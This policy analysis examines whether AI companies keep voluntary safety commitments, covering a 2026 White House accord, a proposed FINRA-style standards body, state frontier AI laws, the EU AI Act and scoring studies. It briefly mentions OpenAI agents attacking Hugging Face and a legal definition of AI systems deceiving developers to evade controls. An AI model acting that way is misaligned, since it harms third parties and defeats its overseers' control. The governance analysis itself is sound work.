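Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and could benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but she is right that the text sets no such rules.

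The National Law Review points out that the Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises and names no federal agency to supervise them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps. They also accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

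Even so, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has resisted calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, signed the Accord and called it "a significant positive step". A proposal with penalties would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

The six companies that signed the Accord are still a small part of the industry. Its opening principle covers every company "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy such models than train them. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but has not signed the Accord.

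### Dates, and a task force

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met with the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA reported that the White House then announced dates for several of the promises.

- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
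- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

These dates make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company does nothing. They also put the auditor in place up to a month before the company must have minimum standards. The auditor could then spot weaknesses before the company settles its standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards will be less independent when checking the company against them. Members of the company's own board are due to review whether it has complied.

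Public interest groups have no role in the Accord and a small one in the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October. The task force's four leaders are all officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

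According to Crowell & Moring, Trump asked the task force to coordinate with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due by about 1 February 2027. Public interest groups may therefore get to put their case to officials, but they do not get any of the three rights that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed: to see what the officials see, to join their negotiations with companies and to enforce the result. CNA's report on the December meeting mentions only officials and companies.

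### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Three of the Accord's signatories had already begun to plan an organisation to write safety standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were discussing it before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had proposed an American standards body in July.

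His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, which writes rules for brokers, inspects their work, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. Under this arrangement, people who understand the business do much of the policing, and a public authority checks that they do it properly.

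Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to "attract world-class technical talent" and pay for a lot of computing.

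The administration was considering something similar in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough internal support, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

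According to The Information's unnamed sources, by late September the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea.

The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. It would certify auditors, which could fill one of the biggest gaps in the Accord. The planners had not decided whether the body should test models itself. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and wanted to supplement its work.

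Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have. It might be able to expel a company that broke its rules, but expulsion would mean little if the company could keep selling its models. FINRA's power to exclude a broker matters because brokers legally need membership to do much of their business. The companies' plan would rely on industry, as FINRA does, but would have no public supervisor, at least at first.

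李 also reports that the first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, without any public or private body governing it.

Even a properly supervised body could end up serving the companies that fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this by having more public governors than industry ones on its board, but critics worry that the public governors' conflicts of interest can change over time.

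The article proposes keeping AI companies' money away from the people who define "safe" and "tested". Industry would instead pay to build and maintain testing tools that all evaluators could share. The body could then benefit from the companies' wealth without the people who write its standards depending on those companies.

The choice of staff could create other conflicts. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, although the planners had not approached everyone on their list. Both have rare expertise, but if Barnes advised the body while still running METR, she would help set standards for certifying organisations like her own.

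Coordination between competitors also carries legal risks. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust cases accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but rules written by a few large companies could favor them even if the rules also make models safer. Public supervision might also reduce the antitrust risk, since American courts have sometimes protected self-regulation in finance from antitrust claims, partly because the SEC oversees it.

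### Who decides whether a company has kept its word

The main criticism of these arrangements is that companies write their own promises, interpret them and judge whether they have kept them. Under the Accord, a company designs its controls, chooses the auditor who checks them, and has its own directors review the result. Some of the same companies would also help decide who qualifies as an auditor, through the planned standards body. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry".

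Government oversight would not satisfy everyone who worries about independence. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies need independent standards and auditing, but opposes a regulator that the White House controls. Such a regulator might be independent of the companies but still serve the president's political interests.

Defenders of cooperation can answer that a company has reasons to behave well even without a formal judge. It wants to keep its good reputation and its customers, and it knows that a scandal might lead to harsh laws.

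Recent events give this answer some support. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. The decisions were voluntary and presumably had some downside for the companies. But both leaders mentioned them while asking for tighter rules, so they do not seem to think that restraint by individual companies is enough.

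Customers are a weaker check than they might seem. Desai points out that a business choosing an AI supplier needs to know who assessed it, what they examined and what they left out, and the Accord lets companies keep all of this private. Customers may also care most about dangers to themselves. A bank has good reason to refuse a model that leaks its data, but less reason to pay extra for one less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

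If a developer and a government institute both keep a bad result secret, the developer's reputation won't suffer. Reputational pressure works better when someone is free to publish, as METR is under its agreement with Anthropic.

The threat of legal action is probably the strongest of these pressures. Crowell & Moring describes private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and foreign governments as increasingly aggressive in investigating harms from AI. A company that signs the Accord gets no protection from most of them. But few of them are parties to the cooperation, and many have the job of contesting companies' claims. The defence of cooperation therefore relies partly on adversarial oversight from outside it.

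## The case that binding law matters more than outside critics

People who put law first think the power to compel a company matters more than whether its checker is friendly or hostile. A critic can embarrass a company and an auditor can write an unfavourable report, but neither can fine the company or force it to hand over a document. A legislature can require the safeguards that a campaign group can only request, give officials the right to inspect them, and punish a company that goes without.

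Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). These tools include measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about a failed check, and a duty to fix whatever the testers find.

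American regulation of medical devices has most of these tools. Rost says a company is accountable when others can see what it does, an authority can make it explain itself, and that authority can impose consequences. The Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for devices that use AI. It reviews them before sale, keeps a database of problems, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates it "strong" on accountability. But the agency has an easier job than the UK AI Security Institute, because most of these devices do one narrow task and, when Rost wrote, none used generative AI.

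Law may also give critics much of their leverage. A journalist can compare a company's conduct with its safety framework only if the company has published one. An employee has less to fear from speaking up if the law bars the company from punishing her for it. Cohen and Rogers made a similar point about habitat planning, where the Endangered Species Act gave developers a reason to negotiate.

### Factories that promised to police themselves

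American air pollution law offers some evidence about when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. A facility can make such a promise without changing anything it does, so they examined when these promises led to better compliance.

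Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, as supporters of binding law would expect. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-regulation worked worst at the facilities that needed it most.

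The finding about threats suggests that a government can't frighten companies into signing commitments and then expect them to comply. A company that signs to make a threat go away gets what it wanted by signing, and may have little reason to keep its promise. Short and Toffel asked whether enforcement strengthens or undermines a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A manager may treat compliance as her own project if she volunteered, but as the regulator's if she signed under pressure.

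There are other possible explanations. The facilities that volunteered without a threat may have been more conscientious to begin with, and regulators may have threatened the ones they already distrusted. Because regulators chose which facilities to threaten, the study cannot fully rule out these explanations.

Close surveillance differs from a threat because inspectors come whether or not a factory has promised anything. They also visit its competitors, so an honest factory is less likely to lose business to one that cheats. This suggests that governments should inspect all companies routinely rather than threaten them until they sign a commitment.

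The United States has done nearly the reverse with AI. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after its agents' attack on Hugging Face alarmed the public. If AI companies behave like the factories Short and Toffel studied, someone should watch these promises particularly closely. The same may be true of pledges that campaigners win through boycotts, although the study covered official sanctions, not campaigns.

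The law also limited what the factories could emit, and inspectors could check whether they complied. Short and Toffel therefore observed self-regulation alongside binding law, and they conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". They did not test whether an outside group could monitor the factories in place of the inspectors.

### Turning promises into duties

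Three American states have made much of the Seoul promise compulsory. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and send the state their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

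Unlike the Seoul commitments, the state laws carry penalties. California can already fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will be able to fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a repeat violation. These fines are small for these companies. The laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first violation would cost them at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

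Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's rules on frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets conditions that the Accord lacks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must employ or hire people who understand the safety of advanced models, and must disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff who did the work. The developer must show the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes.

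Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State officials also get the redacted copy, and DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. The developer can therefore decide, at least at first, how much of the evidence against it reaches the officials who might prosecute it.

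The audit also measures the company mainly against its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must describe, including how the company manages risks from using its models internally, but lets the company set its own thresholds. An undemanding framework could therefore pass, as a weak control could under the Accord. Still, the company could no longer abandon its framework quietly, because it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying.

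The duty to report incidents has a similar limit. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If an AI system hacked another company without causing injury or damage on that scale, the hack would count as a critical safety incident only if the system had also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported.

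European officials have stronger powers. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026.

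| Law | Who can look inside? | Who can enforce it? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No required audit; the state receives reports from the developer | The attorney general | The framework and a report on each new model |
| New York | As in California, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator | The attorney general | As in California |
| Illinois | A hired auditor, every year from 2028 | The attorney general | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
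| European Union | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The Commission, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A summary of the training data; most safety documents go to the Commission |

### What the laws give to outsiders

None of the three states lets a private person or group sue a developer for breaking its frontier AI law. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce the law in each state. The groups therefore lack the right to sue, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought would make a company take them seriously in negotiations.

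The groups do get more to read. A campaigner who can show that a company has ignored its published framework can now accuse it of breaking the law and take the evidence to the attorney general. Illinois must also set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but officials have to review only the reports that developers send, and "may" review those from the public. The state's freedom of information law will not cover the developers' reports, so outsiders will have to rely on an annual summary that names no companies.

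Employees have gained more, although not everywhere. DLA Piper notes that California and Illinois protect whistleblowers but the RAISE Act does not. The Illinois law defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which may leave out an engineer on another team who notices something alarming. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith. That might still not protect a researcher who tells METR about a worrying experiment, because the experiment isn't necessarily a violation.

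### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents, and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The government would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

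Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to a single standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". That is a more demanding test than whether a company has followed its own framework. But Fathom also wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

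OpenAI supports the bill, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. The dispute is mostly about state regulation. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would preserve stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the revisions would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would partly address Fathom's objection. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text as of 29 November.

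Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the whole House in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills expire then. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats may hold out for a stronger bill, but President Trump could veto it, and they are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him. In March, his administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

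### Can law do without outside critics?

Companies can influence laws as well as regulators. Rebecca Kern, a technology policy reporter, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and that a federal law modelled on them would therefore meet less resistance. That influence may explain why the states mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans. Even so, a law that only required what the best companies already do would bind the others, and would stop the best from abandoning those practices when competition got harder.

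Industry doesn't always get its way. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. MultiState says that Illinois adopted outside audits only after advocates had pushed for them in earlier state laws and failed.

The complaint that law is slow has more force. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte says of his own legislation, "It is a frustratingly slow process." States can move faster. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, the House approved it unanimously six days later, and the governor signed it on 6 July. But the audits don't begin until 2028, partly because too few people know how to do them yet. Voluntary agreements can cover some of the gap, and what evaluators learn from them may improve the audits.

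A law can also be poorly designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that bad assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, though a company that passes such an audit can still publicize the result.

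Outsiders are most needed to help enforce the law. State attorneys general have many other industries to police, and they will see redacted audits and whatever incidents the developers choose to recognise. If a company reports nothing, an attorney general will probably learn of the problem from an employee, a journalist or a campaign group. The federal government may not help, since a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

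How much a law depends on outside critics therefore varies with its design. The European Commission can examine a model on its own initiative, so it could catch a company that nobody had complained about. Illinois leaves inspection to an auditor the company hires, so it will rely much more on outsiders to notice what the auditor missed or the company removed. Critics couldn't do the job alone in either place, because they can't make a company open its records, but they can make it harder for officials who have that power not to use it.

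## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Supporters of direct cooperation should expect AI companies to keep most of their promises even when nobody can enforce them. Outside challenge matters less if companies do so, but otherwise someone has to notice and make them change their behavior.

It is hard to determine whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments. A company breaches a commitment when it doesn't do what it promised, such as publishing a document by a certain date. But companies often don't say whether they acted, so outsiders can't tell. A company can also revise a commitment before breaking it, so that it no longer has to do what it first promised.

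### Scoring the White House commitments

In the most thorough study, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that made promises to the Biden administration: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple.

The White House's three-page text did not define what would count as keeping a commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words, and wrote a criterion for each. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 that it met the criterion. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of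 the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
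|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on major social problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies whose models produce no audio or images automatically got full marks. The other eight companies averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Apple scored zero. It had said it intended to label AI-generated images but had shown no evidence of doing so.

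Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give their average score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The averages differ because the higher one includes full marks that Palantir received by default, as it did not seem to develop frontier models, and the lower one counts Palantir as zero.

### From a promise to a point

One indicator on model weights, for example, covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues gave a point to any company that had published evidence of running such a programme for its models or AI services.

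Anthropic received the point because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other businesses but scored zero because it had not said it used such detection to protect its own AI systems. Google and OpenAI also scored zero for lack of evidence. Palantir was the only other company to receive a point, again by default.

The point shows only that a document mentions a programme for detecting theft by staff, so Google may still have one and Anthropic's may not be robust. A high score may therefore reflect little more than good documentation.

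In another example, Amazon and Microsoft both told MIT Technology Review in July 2024 that outside testers had probed their models for flaws. Wang and colleagues gave neither company the point for external red-teaming, because they wanted a public description of an organised exercise and what the outsiders did in it. The companies may have done the testing without publishing such a description, so their statements and the scores could both be right.

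The scores for public reporting come closest to measuring whether companies kept their commitments, because the companies promised to publish this information. All sixteen described what their models could do, and fifteen listed uses they ruled out, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) met the standard for reporting safety evaluations. A score of zero does not prove a breach. The commitments let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and Cohere had published tests for toxicity and bias but got no credit because they did not cover severe risks.

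Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and red-teaming for three, so a company can gain more than twice as many points by documenting its models well as by testing them well.

### Why early signatories did better

Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed that September scored 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the cut-off, so the first group's extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better.

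The voluntary commitments were much the same for every company, but some of the later signatories did little model development, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them.

Six of the seven July signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. These six had the highest scores, averaging 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, is not a member and scored 37 per cent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score suggests that signing early does not explain the high scores. The forum's members also include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to write more documents.

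### The elections accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed the AI Elections Accord at a security conference in Munich. They made eight promises about AI-generated content that might deceive voters, including promises to detect it, respond to it and tell the public what they were doing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on elections, reviewed their progress a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

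The companies had three chances to report what they had done. About 85 per cent answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may take a senator's request more seriously than a nonprofit's, but timing could also explain the difference. Warner wrote in May 2024, while the center wrote in December, after the American election, when interest had probably faded.

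The answers varied in quality. Google described specific measures, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without explaining what they did about it. On average, companies covered about two-thirds of the eight promises. Several reported no progress, which looks like a breach of the promise to be transparent, regardless of what they had done about the other promises.

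The Brennan Center accepted every claim without verifying it and says outsiders often had no way to check. The signatories had not agreed how to measure progress, had left civil society groups out of the accord and had given no outsider a right to audit them. Even Google's detailed answer shows what it spent but doesn't show whether voters saw fewer deceptive videos.

The center also notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election. The accord may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. For future accords, the center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts, so that no company pays its own auditor directly.

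### The Seoul frameworks, two years on

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required companies to publish a document by February 2025. By December 2025, according to METR's index, Nvidia had published a framework and xAI had replaced its draft with a finished version, bringing the total to twelve frameworks from twenty signatories.

The other six companies that had published no framework at METR's earlier count still had not published one. Of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul itself, ten had published a framework, four had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published less than the commitment required.

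The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates part of this record to June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, grades nine developers, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework about sixteen months after the deadline. xAI's finished framework dates from 20 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so it was six months late.

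These are clear breaches, and publicity has not led companies to fix all of them. Mistral had still not published a framework after METR listed it as missing one and the institute ranked it last of the nine developers.

Counting published documents also overstates how well the companies that did publish kept their commitments. The experts who graded the index found that companies rarely gave numerical risk thresholds, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework did not establish who had the authority to act on them. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release reposted by the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports a campaign group's finding that most signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. It names Mistral and also Meta, which had published a framework.

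It is even harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, and the institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. The institute says it can't verify such claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

Its grades also partly reflect its own views. For example, one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though no company promised in Seoul to do so. But anyone can confirm that a framework is missing.

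### When a company changes its promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from February 2026 or later.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but in Version 3.0 (February 2026) it promised only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing.

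The argument for such a condition is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If a careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, less careful companies soon develop the same dangerous abilities. The careful developer also loses the money and advanced models it needs for safety research, and some of its influence over the industry. Anthropic's later position fits this reasoning. By the summer of 2026 it had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

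The index's reviewers were not persuaded. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants the company to reverse it. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their own pledges. They object that if each company excuses itself whenever its rivals are careless, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause was valuable largely because keeping it would be expensive, and a company that drops the promise when it would have to bear that expense still keeps the goodwill it earned by making it.

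A conditional promise can be as good as an unconditional one. If a company says "I will stop if you stop", and someone can check that it does, its rival gains a reason to stop. But "I may carry on if you carry on" gives the rival no such reason. The reviewers read Anthropic's new wording as closer to the second statement, because even if its competitors paused, Anthropic would be committed only to considering a pause. The institute adds that the companies have called for a joint pause without defining what would start it, what would end it or who would decide.

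Anthropic revised its pledge rather than breaching it, because it changed the policy in public, in a numbered version that anyone can compare with the previous one. It has also held back models since then, so the weaker pledge doesn't mean it will never pause. OpenAI's pledge on embedded evaluators is harder to classify, because the company announced narrower terms without saying it had changed its promise.

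But revising a safety framework can make a breach impossible to find. The law firm Freshfields' summary of the Seoul commitments includes no exception for competitors' actions, so a company that released a model above its own risk threshold because a rival had done so would break its commitment. If it raised the threshold first, it could release the same model and truthfully say that it had followed its framework.

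Companies need to be able to correct their policies. Someone writing about AI in 2023 was bound to get things wrong, and a company that could never change a promise would make only vague ones. A fair test might be whether the company gives its reasons and announces the change before it has a model that would fail the old rule. Someone outside the company would have to check the timing, and would need to know the company's test results and when it got them.

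### What the record can't show

Even if OpenAI did all 25 of the things for which it got points, it might have done them without making any commitments. Wang and colleagues think market forces explain why every company described its models' abilities, since such descriptions help sell the models. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy eight months before it made its promise in Seoul, so that promise could not have been the reason for the policy.

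The best way to tell whether a promise changed anything is to compare companies that made it with similar ones that didn't. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a crude comparison. Five of the seven Seoul signatories it covers have published frameworks, while the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have not. This is consistent with the promise having worked, but two companies are very few, both are Chinese and operate under different laws from most of the others, and companies that already planned to publish a framework may have been more willing to sign.

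xAI is a more interesting case, because it finished its framework after signing. But it also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The institute says that several companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of what looks like late compliance with a voluntary promise may really be early compliance with a law.

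The effect of critics is even harder to isolate. These companies made their promises in public, and journalists, researchers and campaigners have watched them ever since. There is no data on similar AI companies that went unwatched. The scores therefore don't show whether OpenAI would have scored as high without critics, or whether more criticism would have raised the low scores of other companies.

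Researchers could get better data by scoring companies shortly before they sign and at intervals afterwards, using the same criteria, and by scoring similar companies that have not yet signed. A government could help by inviting companies to sign in random order, perhaps six months apart. The first two groups of companies to sign the White House commitments did so only two months apart and differed from the start.

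Measuring the effect of scrutiny would require varying it. The signatories of an agreement like the elections accord could let an independent body choose half of them at random and tell those companies in advance that they will be audited in detail. If those companies then did more to keep their commitments than the others, the prospect of an audit would be the likely reason. With 27 companies, such a trial would detect only a large effect. A similar trial could directly test whether the auditor needs to be an opponent by comparing audits by neutral experts with audits by a campaign group.

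Evaluators inside a company could also examine when managers decided to run a test or delay a release, and whether those managers mentioned a promise, a law, a customer or likely press coverage. Managers who know that outsiders will read their messages may word them carefully, so the evaluators would need to interview people as well.

The most revealing evidence would come from promises that had become commercially damaging to keep. A developer loses almost nothing by describing a model's abilities, but it could lose a lot of business by withholding a finished model that exceeds its own risk threshold while a rival prepares to launch. Such conflicts are rare, and at most companies outsiders will hear about one only if the company or an employee tells them.

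## What outside groups have achieved with AI companies, and what limits them

Outside groups have caught several AI companies breaking their promises or interpreting them loosely. It is harder to show that this changed what a company did next, because journalists, lawmakers and competitors were usually pressing the same company at the same time. Comparing dates can rule out some claims of influence, since a complaint can't have caused something that happened before it.

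### Google's missing safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model for free without publishing anything about its safety tests. Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) would follow at the full launch. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken promises to the American government and at international summits.

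Google published a short model card a week later, and on 28 April it added 17 pages on specific tests. The new pages mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* notes that Google's later technical reports did not name them either.

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Its volunteers emailed their members of parliament, and about 60 British parliamentarians signed its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to give a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when.

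Google denied breaking its commitments. But it told TIME, which had seen the letter in advance, that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and had received it only after release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. It had not answered an earlier press question about government testing.

This disclosure is the clearest result of the campaign. Google had promised in Seoul to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in its testing. It gave more of that explanation five months after the release, when 60 parliamentarians and a magazine were asking for it together. The campaign did not bring about the model card or the 17 pages, which came four months before the letter. Even the press may have had little to do with the card, since Google had said it would publish one later.

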